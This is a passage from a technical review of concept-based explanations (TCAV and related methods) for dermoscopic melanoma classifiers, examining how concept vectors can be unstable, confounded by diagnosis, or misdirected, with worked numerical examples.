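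Their main concern is that scores are least stable when the derivatives are near zero, which is where a concept's influence is most in doubt. A CAV depends on which images the researcher collected, so every derivative contains some error. If a concept has no real influence, that error determines the derivative's sign. Collecting more images makes the CAV more accurate but doesn't stabilize the score, because an error of any size is enough to make a true value of zero come out positive or negative.

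A derivative of exactly zero counts against the concept. This could matter if the melanoma logit rises as a faint veil becomes clear and then stays level. A melanoma with a very clear veil would then have a derivative of zero, even though the veil may have determined the diagnosis. The derivative measures the effect of making the veil slightly clearer, not the effect of removing it.

### When everything above the layer is linear

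Another limit depends on the choice of layer. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that if the part of the network above the chosen layer is linear, the score can only be 0 or 1. The proof takes a few lines. A linear h has the form

h(a) = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w a fixed list of weights and b a constant. Its gradient is w for every image, so S(x) = w · v, which doesn't contain x. If w · v is positive, every image has a positive derivative and the score is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The images in the class make no difference at all. A melanoma classifier would get the same TCAV score for the veil from photographs of cats as from photographs of melanomas.

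Aslam and colleagues point out that this is usually the case at the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three common network families. In the simple network design described earlier, it is also true one step before, at the late feature maps, because averaging a map is a linear operation. The score for the whole class then depends only on the sign of a single number.

Averaging over many CAVs can hide the problem. In one experiment, Aslam and colleagues trained networks to recognise blonde hair in portraits and tested whether the class for other hair colours was sensitive to neckties, using 30 CAVs per layer. At the last convolutional block of an Inception v3 network, the mean score was 0.533 and the standard deviation 0.507. Sixteen runs with a score of 1 and fourteen with a score of 0 would produce exactly these values. Within each run, all the portraits therefore probably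 had the same sign of sensitivity to neckties, and the sign changed between runs because the CAV changed. The mean alone would usually be read as showing that neckties had no consistent effect across the portraits. At the average-pooling layer directly above, all 30 runs gave a score of 1.

### Checklist criteria in one melanoma classifier

Lucieri and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply concept-based explanations to a skin lesion classifier. They chose to explain a network that others had trained. The RECOD Lab at the University of Campinas had combined seven base networks for the 2017 ISIC challenge and achieved the best AUC for melanoma, 87.4%. Lucieri and colleagues explained only one of the seven, an Inception v4 network trained on 9,640 images, so the 87.4% doesn't apply to the network they tested.

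They computed CAVs at layer mixed_6h. Several convolutional blocks with non-linear steps lie between this layer and the logits, so the gradient can differ between images and TCAV scores can fall between 0 and 1. The concepts came from Derm7pt and PH2. The images with and without each concept were all dermoscopic photographs of lesions, whereas Kim and colleagues had used pictures from other sources. This makes the comparison more specific, because a CAV can't separate the two sets just by telling skin from everything else.

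For each concept, they balanced the number of images with and without it, split the images into training and validation sets, and repeated this 20 times to obtain 20 CAVs. They also computed 50 random CAVs, each from 1,000 randomly labelled images drawn from 2,870 lesions in the ISIC archive that were neither melanomas nor naevi. They then used a t-test at the 5% level to compare each concept's scores with those of the random CAVs. They tested the naevus, melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis classes from the 2017 challenge.

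The paper shows accuracies and TCAV scores as bars without listing the values, so its findings mostly concern direction. On Derm7pt, the linear classifiers for all concepts were significantly more accurate than the random baseline, so the network encoded something that corresponds at least partly to each label. Lucieri and colleagues concede that the accuracies might not seem very high, but note that a CAV requires a linear classifier.

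Results on PH2 were much weaker, with many concept classifiers barely better than the baseline. Lucieri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. PH2 has only 25 lesions with regression structures and 30 with streaks. A balanced regression set has about 50 images, so if a fifth are used for validation, each validation image changes the accuracy by 10 percentage points. Lucieri and colleagues dropped every PH2 concept with an accuracy below 55%, but a CAV with 56% accuracy still represents its concept poorly.

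The Derm7pt scores for naevi matched what a dermatologist would expect. A typical pigment network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules favoured the naevus class. An atypical network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil counted against it. The pattern was reversed for melanoma. One result, for pigment networks of any type, was not significant.

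The PH2 concepts that passed the threshold included two properties of the whole lesion, which heatmaps can't show. Three or more colours and asymmetry in both axes favoured melanoma, while symmetry favoured naevus. But PH2 has few such lesions and contains only naevi and melanomas, so these CAVs may partly represent the diagnosis rather than the concept.

Lucieri and colleagues describe the melanoma criteria as having a "strong negative influence" on the naevus class, although they also state that the score ignores magnitude. A low score shows that the concept lowered the naevus logit in most naevi, but not by how much, so ranking concepts by TCAV score ranks them by the consistency of their effect.

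The reversal in scores between naevus and melanoma is also closer to one finding than to two. Training rewards a network for raising the correct class's logit relative to the others, so whatever raises the melanoma logit will tend to lower the naevus logit.

Lucieri and colleagues checked CAVs visually by sorting test images by their position along each CAV and displaying the five at each end. For typical pigment network, irregular streaks and regression structures, they found the concept clearly visible in the first five images and virtually absent in the last five. Kim and colleagues used the same check and found that the striped images closest to a "CEO" concept showed pinstripes. Sorting can expose a badly chosen CAV, but it doesn't involve the logit, so it can't show whether the classifier uses the concept for its diagnosis. Showing only ten images from the extremes also leaves out the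 harder lesions in between.

### Why did keratosis resemble melanoma?

The scores for seborrhoeic keratosis were similar to those for melanoma, which is surprising because keratosis is benign. On Derm7pt, most of the melanoma criteria also made the classifier more likely to predict keratosis. The main exception was pigment networks in general, which made that prediction less likely. On PH2, asymmetry and three or more colours made a keratosis prediction more likely, but a typical network did not.

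Lucieri and colleagues offer a clinical explanation, citing a dermoscopic study that confirmed network-like structures in seborrhoeic keratoses. These structures look slightly different from a true pigment network, so the classifier may have represented them in the same way as an atypical one. The study also found dots and blue-grey areas in keratoses, which could explain the scores for irregular dots and the veil. If this explanation is right, the classifier responds to real features that the two diagnoses share.

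This is possible, but the concept datasets give reason to doubt it. Lucieri and colleagues excluded keratoses from Derm7pt because it had only 45 of them, and PH2 contains none, so all their CAVs came from melanomas and naevi. If melanoma is much more common among lesions with a veil than among those without, the veil CAV may point partly from naevus towards melanoma. Moving the activations along it would then take them away from naevus, which alone could raise the logits of both other classes.

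A high score for keratosis also doesn't mean that the concept makes a diagnosis of keratosis more likely. Suppose all three logits are 0, so each class has a probability of 33%. If a step along the veil's CAV changes the naevus logit to −2, the melanoma logit to 2 and the keratosis logit to 0.5, the probability of melanoma rises to 81% and that of keratosis falls to 18%. TCAV still counts the step in favour of keratosis, because the keratosis logit rose. Scores based on the difference between the keratosis and melanoma logits would better show how the network tells the two apart.

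### Other layers and other runs

Lucieri and colleagues reported results for one layer, and there is evidence that another layer could have given different ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, computed TCAV scores in eight convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 that recognises everyday objects. They used a consistency measure that falls when significant scores for the same concept and class point in opposite directions in different layers. It averaged 0.868 over 96 concept-class pairs, but 13 pairs were below 0.5. For those pairs, a researcher could report a significant result that the concept favours the class or that it counts against it, depending on the layer.

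Aslam and colleagues repeated the exercise on skin lesions. They trained three networks to separate melanoma from seven other diagnoses in the 2019 ISIC data and tested eight concepts from Derm7pt, with 70 images per concept. They computed the CAVs for each layer with both a support vector machine and SignalCAV. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose boundary depends on the images closest to it. For two groups of images, SignalCAV amounts to the average activations with the concept minus the average without it.

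The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores across runs. It also gives the agreement between the average-pooling layer and each of five earlier layers, calculated as 1 minus the average difference between their scores.

| Network | Standard deviation, support vector machine | Standard deviation, SignalCAV | Agreement, support vector machine | Agreement, SignalCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
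| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.89–1.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.55–0.95 |
| Inception v3 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.72–1.00 |

TCAV scores range from 0 to 1. When support vector machines were used to compute the CAVs, changing the training images typically shifted a melanoma classifier's scores by 0.25 to 0.31. In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, changing the layer shifted the scores by 0.2 to 0.3 on average. A single score from a single layer is therefore weak evidence about a dermoscopic concept, and the 20 repetitions that Lucieri and colleagues used were necessary.

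SignalCAV reduced the variation between runs in all three networks, since an average depends less on individual images than a boundary does. It also made the layers of ResNet-50 and Inception v3 agree more closely. Part of this agreement is automatic, because averaging is the only operation between the last convolutional block and the average-pooling layer of these networks, and the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. SignalCAV must therefore give the same sign at both layers, which explains the perfect agreement of 1.00. In DenseNet-121, agreement was as low as 0.55 at one layer.

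Aslam and colleagues recommend computing scores at the average-pooling layer as a fast substitute for the layers just before it. But all scores at that layer are 0 or 1, so they don't show how a concept's effect differs between lesions. Stable scores also aren't necessarily faithful. If every set of veil images contains more melanomas than the images without a veil, the averages will reproduce that difference in every run.

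### Forty-eight classifiers and three test datasets

In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025) asked whether TCAV results still hold on photographs from a different clinic. Classifiers often lose accuracy when the camera, contrast or brightness changes. If the explanations changed too, they would be hard to use outside the hospital where researchers had checked them.

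They trained 16 network architectures, built on four well-known convolutional networks, to distinguish melanoma from naevus. They trained each architecture separately on BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK, which gave 48 networks. For each network, they computed 20 CAVs for each of eight Derm7pt concepts, then calculated TCAV scores on images from all three datasets.

The linear classifiers detected the concepts in unseen Derm7pt images with a mean F1 score of 0.705. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1. Random classifiers averaged 0.510, and only 25 of the 7,680 concept classifiers scored below 0.5, most of them for the blue-whitish veil.

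The random baseline may make the average F1 of 0.705 look better than it is. If half the test images contain a concept, a classifier that always answers "present" has a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667, so the average concept classifier would be only slightly better by this measure. The paper describes its test images as balanced in one place and as left in their original proportions in another. If they were left in their original proportions, always answering "present" would score lower for the rarer concepts, and 0.705 would be more impressive.

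The TCAV results differed significantly from the random baseline in 78.1% of cases. In the other 21.9%, there was no evidence that the network was sensitive to the dermatological concept in either direction. The share of results that match clinical teaching may be lower than 78.1%, because a score can be significant even when the concept affects the prediction in the opposite direction from what clinicians are taught.

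To compare so many scores, Schwinghammer and colleagues averaged them over concepts and runs into concept detection scores. They first inverted some scores so that 1 always means the expected direction. For naevus images, they kept the TCAV scores of benign concepts such as regular streaks and subtracted those of melanoma concepts such as the veil from 1. A veil score of 0.2 therefore contributes 0.8 to the average.

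Schwinghammer and colleagues call the result "concept knowledge" and describe a score of 1 as perfect detection. The expected direction comes from dermatology, so the score is higher when the network agrees with dermatologists, which is evidence of plausibility. A network that consistently used irregular streaks as a sign of a naevus would get a low score, even if TCAV described the network faithfully.

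Networks trained on BCN20000 had the highest concept detection scores overall, and those trained on MSK had the lowest, particularly for benign concepts. The choice of test dataset made almost no difference. Median scores differed between test datasets by 0.022 on average and 0.054 at most. Each network's largest difference averaged between 0.019 and 0.056, depending on the training data and the group of concepts. Some networks differed more, by as much as 0.238 for benign concepts in one trained on HAM10000.

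Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that the networks' concept knowledge depends little on the dataset used to measure it, although their accuracy does depend on the dataset. They see this as support for using TCAV in new clinics without further adjustment.

### How much of the stability is automatic?

The scores may also be stable because Schwinghammer and colleagues computed their CAVs close to the output, at the first flattening or regularisation layer after the last convolutional layer. If all the operations after that layer are linear, then by Aslam and colleagues' theorem the scores can't depend on the test images, and the difference between test datasets is exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. This explanation is an inference from the choice of layer. Schwinghammer and colleagues don't discuss it, and their paper doesn't describe the later layers, so it can't be confirmed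 from the paper.

Strict linearity can't be the whole explanation. Each network had a largest difference between test datasets, and the median of these differences ranged from 0.013 to 0.030 across the groups. If the same CAVs were used for all three datasets, a network that was linear above the chosen layer would have shown no difference, so at least half of the networks must have had some non-linear step above that layer.

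A single non-linear step, however, leaves little room for the TCAV score to change. Suppose three units lie between the layer and the melanoma logit, and each is either active or inactive for a given image. Moving along the veil's CAV changes the logit at a rate of 0.6 through the first unit, 0.3 through the second and −0.2 through the third, while inactive units contribute nothing. The derivative is therefore at least 0.4 whenever the first unit is active. If that unit stayed active in every photograph, a new camera could switch the other two on or off and the TCAV score would still be 1.

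The same reasoning could explain why accuracy fell on new datasets while the scores held steady. Accuracy depends on each image's activations, but with a linear top, the TCAV score doesn't use the test images' activations. If a new camera shifted those activations so far that the classifier called every naevus a melanoma, the TCAV scores would not change.

Repeating the comparison at a layer with several non-linear blocks above it, such as mixed_6h, would better test whether sensitivity to concepts carries over between clinics. Publishing the derivatives for individual images would also help, because identical values across a whole test set would show that the network is linear above the tested layer.

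## Does a concept vector represent the concept it is named after?

A TCAV score describes a direction in a network's activations, which the researcher names after the labels in the concept dataset. The name fits only if the concept is the only consistent difference between the images with it and the images without it. Dermoscopic concepts rarely meet this condition, because dermatologists look for most of them for their association with melanoma.

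### Confounding by diagnosis

Suppose a researcher collects 100 images with a blue-whitish veil and 100 without one, and that 60 of the images with a veil and 15 of those without show melanomas. (These numbers are illustrative.) Suppose also that the network encodes nothing about the veil but separates melanomas from other lesions perfectly. A linear classifier that answers "veil" for every melanoma and "no veil" for every other lesion correctly labels 60 of the images with a veil and 85 of those without, an accuracy of 72.5%.

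The resulting CAV points from other lesions towards melanoma. Moving an image's activations in this direction raises the melanoma logit for nearly every image, so the TCAV score for melanoma is close to 1. A reader would conclude that the veil counts towards a melanoma prediction, although this network can't detect a veil.

An accuracy of 72.5% would not look suspicious. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues' better set of CAVs for dermoscopic concepts in a melanoma classifier had accuracies between 60% and 75%. The example's F1 score of 0.69 is also close to the mean of 0.705 that Schwinghammer and colleagues found across 48 networks. A direction that encoded only melanoma could reach the lower end of the accuracy range even if the concept were more weakly associated with melanoma than in the example. Carrera and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.8 for an atypical pigment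 network. If half the lesions with such a network were melanomas, this ratio would mean that 26% of the lesions without one were also melanomas, and the melanoma direction would detect the atypical network with 62% accuracy. Accuracies at this level therefore can't rule out that published CAVs encode only the diagnosis, though they don't prove it.

Comparing the score with those of random CAVs doesn't rule out that a concept vector represents melanoma rather than the concept it is named after. A random CAV comes from randomly labelled images, so melanomas are about equally common in both groups and the vector has no consistent relation to the diagnosis. A melanoma direction differs clearly from such vectors and passes the t-test, whatever it is called. The test can therefore show that a direction matters to the classifier without showing which concept it represents.

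A better check is to compute the CAV within one diagnosis, such as from melanomas with and without a veil. The diagnosis is then the same in both groups, so it can't help the linear classifier separate them. In the example, accuracy on new images would fall to about 50%, showing that the network doesn't encode the veil. If accuracy stayed high, a high TCAV score would be much better evidence about the veil itself. The researcher could also compute a second CAV from naevi and see whether it points in a similar direction.

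This check needs more labelled images than researchers often have. Derm7pt has 182 melanomas and naevi with a veil, and splitting them by diagnosis leaves fewer images in each group. Some confounding may also remain, since melanomas with a veil could be larger or darker than other melanomas. Without this check, researchers cannot rule out that the diagnosis accounts for part of the clinically expected pattern that Lucieri and colleagues found.

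### Entanglement with other concepts

The diagnosis is one of many things that a CAV can pick up by accident. Nicolson and colleagues define a CAV v₁ as entangled with a second concept if

a⁺ · v₁ > a⁻ · v₁

for all activations a⁺ from images with the second concept and a⁻ from images without it. A CAV for streaks is entangled with the veil, for instance, if images with a veil lie further along it than images without one. In practice, they measure the cosine similarity between CAVs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

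Experiments with computer-generated images tested how an association between two concepts affects their CAVs. The images, called Elements, show simple objects whose colour, shape and texture can be controlled. In one version, all combinations were equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In another, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangles always occurred together, the CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

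The association also distorted TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers when all combinations were equally likely. When only triangles could be red, red also had a high score. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used colour. But a network could give red triangles a slightly higher logit without making any mistakes. Recolouring a triangle and measuring the change in the logit would be a more direct test.

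Concept vectors for checklist criteria can be distorted in the same way. If the images with irregular streaks in a concept dataset often also show a blue-whitish veil, a classifier that responds only to the veil could get a high TCAV score for streaks.

Concepts that exclude each other can also become entangled. In Elements, each object has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities, so the CAV for red also represented "not blue" and "not green". In Derm7pt, a lesion labelled as having an atypical pigment network cannot also be labelled as having a typical one, so a CAV for the atypical network may partly represent the absence of a typical network.

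### The images without the concept

A researcher has to choose which images count as lacking the concept, and this choice can change what the CAV represents. Nicolson and colleagues tried two choices with a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma in the 2019 ISIC data (AUC 0.91). For each of 12 concepts from Derm7pt, they used 70 images and computed 30 CAVs. CAV accuracy was only 50–65% when the images without the concept were random, but 60–75% when they were images that Derm7pt labels "absent" for that feature, such as lesions with no vascular structures.

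The more accurate CAVs had another problem. Regular and irregular vascular structures have opposite clinical meanings, so their CAVs should be less similar to each other than to those of other concepts. But the CAV for irregular structures was the only one with a positive similarity (0.11) to the CAV for regular structures. Other opposed pairs often showed the same pattern, but it disappeared with random images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect the CAVs were similar because both came from a comparison with the same "absent" images.

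This could happen even in a classifier with two activations, where the first measures how many network lines a lesion has and the second measures how even they are. Suppose a typical network has the activations (2, 1), an atypical one (2, −1), and a lesion without a network (0, 0). The CAV that separates typical networks from lesions without a network points along (2, 1), and the CAV that separates atypical networks from the same lesions points along (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly represent the presence of lines.

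If each extra unit of lines lowers the melanoma logit by 1, and so does each extra unit of evenness, then moving along (2, −1) changes the logit by −2 + 1 = −1, so an atypical network seems to count against melanoma. A relative CAV that runs from the typical to the atypical network points along (0, −1), and moving along it raises the logit by 1. Both results are correct, because the first is the effect of adding an atypical network to a lesion that has none, while the second is the effect of making an existing network irregular.

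In the melanoma experiment, the choice of image set made little difference to the TCAV scores. With either set, atypical and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores, because one set barely detected the concepts and the other didn't seem to represent them. Confounding by diagnosis could explain why the scores were plausible anyway. If irregular features are more common in melanomas, both sets of CAVs may point partly towards melanoma.

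Earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which Nicolson and colleagues cite, showed that CAVs are sensitive to the choice of concept dataset. The melanoma experiment also shows that replacing only the images without the concept can change a CAV's meaning.

Some concepts are also easier to detect than others. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three possible shortcuts by hand: rulers, dark corners and dark borders (rectangular black areas). CAVs detected these with 80–90% accuracy, probably because they are visually simple. Concepts that are harder to detect are more prone to confounding. If the veil is hard to detect, for example, a linear classifier improves its accuracy more by using the diagnosis instead.

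Even the CAVs for simple concepts depended on the sample of images. To find out which parts of the image a CAV represented, Nicolson and colleagues rearranged its numbers into the layer's grid and calculated the vector's length at each position. The CAVs for dark borders were strongest at the top, which suggested that they represented borders elsewhere poorly. Randomly flipping the images in the concept dataset barely changed this pattern, but it made the CAVs more accurate and the TCAV scores for the shortcuts significant in more layers. Before the flips, the scores had provided little evidence that the classifier was sensitive to these shortcuts, evidently partly because of the concept dataset.

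### Different layers give different vectors

Nicolson and colleagues also explain why TCAV scores for the same concept can contradict each other between layers. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. Two CAVs, v₁ in the earlier layer and v₂ in the later one, have the same effect on the network if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every image. This fails even for a single unit that sets negative values to zero. If v₁ adds 1 to the unit's input, an input of 2 becomes 3 and the output also rises by 1. An input of −3 becomes −2, but the output stays at zero. No single v₂ can match both changes.

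They prove that the equation can hold only if f is linear, apart from a possible component that repeats exactly with every step along v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have such a component. In a ResNet-50 for everyday photographs, they measured the gap between the two sides of the equation for the concept "striped". The gap was smaller than for random CAVs, so the layers did share some information about stripes. But it remained above zero even when they adjusted v₂ to close it.

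CAVs can be accurate and still give contradictory results in different layers. In Elements, CAVs detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. Yet for the class "solid red squares", crosses had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Across Elements, 23% of concept-class combinations scored 0.5 or lower on the consistency measure, which runs from 0 to 1. In the melanoma classifier, rulers seemed to favour melanoma in one layer and count against it in a later one. The two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either result.

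Nicolson and colleagues speculate that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept, in which case both results could be correct. They recommend computing CAVs in several layers. If the scores disagree, researchers know not to rely on just one. Agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the CAVs in every layer are computed from the same concept dataset. If that dataset is confounded with melanoma, it can produce the same misleading score each time.

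### When the best detector points the wrong way

A CAV can mislead even when the concept dataset has no confounding. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show that the direction that best separates images with and without a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. They call this directional divergence.

Suppose a layer has two activations, one that responds to both the veil and the photograph's brightness, and one that responds only to brightness. If c stands for the veil and n for brightness, which is unrelated noise here, the activations are (c + n, n).

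| Photograph | First activation | Second activation | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, no veil | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dim, veil | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright, no veil | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bright, veil | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first activation can't detect the veil by itself, because it is higher for a bright photograph without a veil than for a dim one with a veil. Subtracting the second activation cancels the brightness and separates the photographs perfectly. The best linear classifier does this, so its CAV points along (1, −1). But adding a veil to a photograph moves its activations along (1, 0).

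Suppose the melanoma logit equals the second activation, so the classifier uses brightness and ignores the veil. Its gradient is (0, 1) for every image, so the derivative along the CAV is always −1/√2, or about −0.71. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which people would read as the veil having a strong influence against melanoma.

The size of the error depends on the noise. Let the shared noise move the two activations along (sin τ, cos τ) with a variance of 1, and let each activation have independent noise with a variance of σ² as well. If the veil moves only the first activation, the direction with the least noise for a given signal is

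(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and support vector machines tend to favour directions with less noise. With τ = 45° and no independent noise, the formula gives (1, −1), as in the example. With σ² = 0.5, it gives (1, −0.5), which is closer to the veil's true direction but still wrong. The error disappears if the shared noise affects only one activation.

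The scale of the activations causes a similar error. If one activation is multiplied by ten, the concept changes it by ten times as much, but its weight in the logistic regression only needs to be a tenth as large. Rescaling the activations before fitting the regression helps, but researchers often skip this step.

### Using averages to find the direction

Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based CAVs, which are computed by predicting each activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations as in an ordinary CAV. With two groups of images, the result is the difference between the groups' average activations, the same as in SignalCAV. In the table above, the averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so the pattern-based CAV is (1, 0), which is the veil's true direction.

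For the classifier that uses only brightness, the derivative along this CAV is zero. With real photographs, small differences in average brightness would make the TCAV score 1 in some runs and 0 in others. The scores would average about 0.5, which readers would correctly interpret as no consistent influence.

Pahde and colleagues tested pattern-based CAVs on concepts whose true direction they could calculate. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in the 2019 ISIC data and trained networks on the modified dataset. They then calculated the timestamp's direction by comparing a network's activations for the same photograph with and without the timestamp. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than CAVs from a support vector machine. They were also closer to the true direction for a brightness change in hand radiographs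 and for the body parts of computer-generated birds. The support vector machine was better at detecting whether a concept was present, which is what it optimises.

The birds were also used to test TCAV scores. Each class was defined by one part, such as the beak or wings, so an accurate network had to use that part and the score should have been far from 0.5. With VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from linear classifiers gave scores closer to it. With ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance. That may have been automatic, because little or nothing above that network's last convolutional layer is non-linear, and any vector gets a score of 0 or 1 if everything above the layer is linear. Distance from 0.5 also ignores the sign of the influence, so a method that always found a negative influence where the true one was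 positive would still get a perfect result.

In a more practical test, Pahde and colleagues tried to use CAVs to remove a shortcut by training networks further with a penalty for sensitivity along the CAV. When every test image had a timestamp, the accuracy of the ResNet18 skin lesion classifier rose from 54% to 73% with a pattern-based CAV, but only to 59% with one from a support vector machine. But on clean images, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based CAV and to 82% with the other. The pattern-based direction may have encoded useful diagnostic information as well as the timestamp.

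They also tried to remove a real shortcut, the plasters visible in some ISIC photographs. In VGG16, the share of heatmap relevance on the plaster fell from 51% to 31% with the pattern-based CAV and to 46% with the support vector machine. The true direction of a dermoscopic criterion such as irregular streaks is much harder to calculate, because streaks are not as easy to paste into a photograph as timestamps and plasters.

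### Averages still pick up correlated concepts

The argument for pattern-based CAVs assumes that the noise is unrelated to the concept. Suppose instead that three in four photographs with a veil are bright, compared with one in four without. The averages become (3.25, 2.25) and (0.75, 0.75), and the pattern-based CAV points along (2.5, 1.5). For the classifier that uses only brightness, the derivative is now positive for every image and the TCAV score is 1. The linear classifier's CAV still points along (1, −1) and gives a score of 0. The veil has no influence on this classifier, but the pattern-based score implies a positive influence for every image and the linear classifier's score implies a negative one.

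The problem is especially clear at a layer where everything above is linear. If the logit is w · a + b, and m₊ and m₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, the derivative along a pattern-based CAV has the same sign as

w · (m₊ − m₋) = average logit with the concept − average logit without it

So the TCAV score is 1 whenever images with the concept have a higher average melanoma logit than images without it. A classifier can meet this condition without using the concept. Suppose the network that detects ink marks gives every melanoma a logit of 2 and every other lesion −2. In the original example with 60 and 15 melanomas, the average logit is 0.4 with a veil and −1.4 without one. The veil therefore gets a score of 1, although the network uses only ink. Both averages would be 2 if only melanomas were compared.

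Pahde and colleagues recognise that other concepts can act as noise, and they suggest separating correlated concept directions as a topic for future research.

### ICON decomposition

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, including Pahde and Dreyer, 2026) addresses correlated concepts by analysing all of them together with the diagnosis. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for stronger concepts.

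The method first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. It then divides the variation that each combination explains among the original concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. For example, suppose the diagnosis alone explains 30% of the variation, the veil alone 20%, and the two together 32%. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, it gets 30% and the veil gets the remaining 2%. The method also reports the unexplained 68%, which may mean that important concepts are missing or that the network encodes them in a non-linear way.

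Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin images from the 2019 ISIC data, but only for artefacts such as rulers, plasters and inserted marks. In one experiment, they inserted the outline of a microscope lens into melanoma test images, varying the correlation between the artefact and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. This artefact was absent from the VGG-16 classifier's training images, so the classifier couldn't have learned to use it as a shortcut. The total importance was divided among nine artefacts and nine diagnostic classes, so an equal share would have been 5.6%. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers at every correlation tested. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from the activations, gave it up to 12%, and scores from ordinary and pattern-based CAVs stayed high.

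In another experiment, the classifier had learned to use the lens outline, but its training images contained no timestamps. When timestamps appeared with the outline in the test images, pattern-based CAVs assigned the timestamps about 9% of the importance, ordinary CAVs between 0.5% and 11%, and ICON again less than 1%. These results confirm on skin images that averaging doesn't keep correlated concepts from affecting CAVs.

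ICON did respond to shortcuts that classifiers had learned. As the share of melanoma training images with the lens outline increased from 0% to 90%, the outline's importance at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. In the classifier that had never learned to use the outline, it was detectable in early layers but not in later ones. Testing for a concept at several layers can thus help distinguish information that a network merely encodes from information that reaches its output.

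Rane and colleagues designed the allocation rule to reduce false alarms, which suits a search for shortcuts. The rule is less suitable for dermoscopic criteria, because a classifier that uses the veil to recognise melanoma will have activations in which the veil and the diagnosis overlap. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, the rule assigns this overlap to the diagnosis. In the example above, the veil gets only 2%, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. A low ICON value for a criterion therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignores it.

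Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's results with separate tests because the method measures only associations. In their simulations, ICON's accuracy levelled off at about 250 labelled images, so Derm7pt should be large enough for a first trial on dermoscopic concepts.

### Concepts named by a language model

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, avoid manual concept labels altogether. In their method, language-anchored decomposition, a language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for each diagnosis. An image-text model then estimates how well each description fits each position in the image. The method keeps these estimates fixed and looks for one direction per description, so that together they reproduce the classifier's activations:

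A ≈ S Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations at one position, S holds the estimates, and each column of W is a concept's direction. Akash and colleagues argue that this makes the concept's name part of the calculation. But the name is only as reliable as the estimates in S. If "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" had identical maps in S, the reconstruction would depend only on the sum of their two directions, and swapping their names would not change the fit.

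Akash and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of HAM10000 images with a balanced accuracy of 84.6%. They removed the most important concepts and scored the fall in performance, with higher scores for larger falls. The score was 0.418 for the skin classifier and 0.954 for a classifier of retinal photographs. Two comparison methods scored lower on the skin images, at 0.366 and 0.254. When they inserted the top concepts, the skin classifier's score was 0.980, so the concepts were nearly sufficient for its decisions but not very necessary.

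The concept maps suggest a reason, as most of the concepts lay on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, with basal cell carcinoma as the main exception. In a naevus, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around the lesion, while its pigmented centre was inactive. In a melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" lay on the margin and nearby skin, and neither is a checklist criterion. Akash and colleagues attribute the low removal score to the texture inside the lesion, such as the pigment network and variations in colour, which the classifier could still use. They report this as a limitation and advise against reading the explanations as complete clinical reasoning.

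A ring named "irregular shape" is also as ambiguous as a bright ring on a heatmap. The name comes from the image-text model, so readers can't tell from it which property of the border the classifier uses.

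## Which features change a classifier's diagnosis when the image is altered?

To find out whether a classifier responds to a feature, researchers can change that feature in a photograph and run the classifier again. If x is a photograph of a lesion with a blue-whitish veil and x′ is a copy without the veil, the veil's effect on the melanoma logit for that lesion is

z(x) − z(x′)

A heatmap of x marks places but not their properties, so it can't give this difference. A correlation can also mislead. The ink-detecting network described earlier has a higher average logit for lesions with a veil, but its logit doesn't change when someone paints over the veil.

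The subtraction isolates the veil only if x and x′ differ in nothing else that the classifier can detect, which is hard to achieve. Brown paint over a veil also reduces the number of colours in the lesion and may leave a visible seam. In the concept sweeps of Rahman and colleagues, changing the pigmentation setting also changed the veil. A control edit helps to detect such side effects. If the same brown patch on an ordinary part of the lesion moves the logit just as much, the paint caused the change, not the missing veil.

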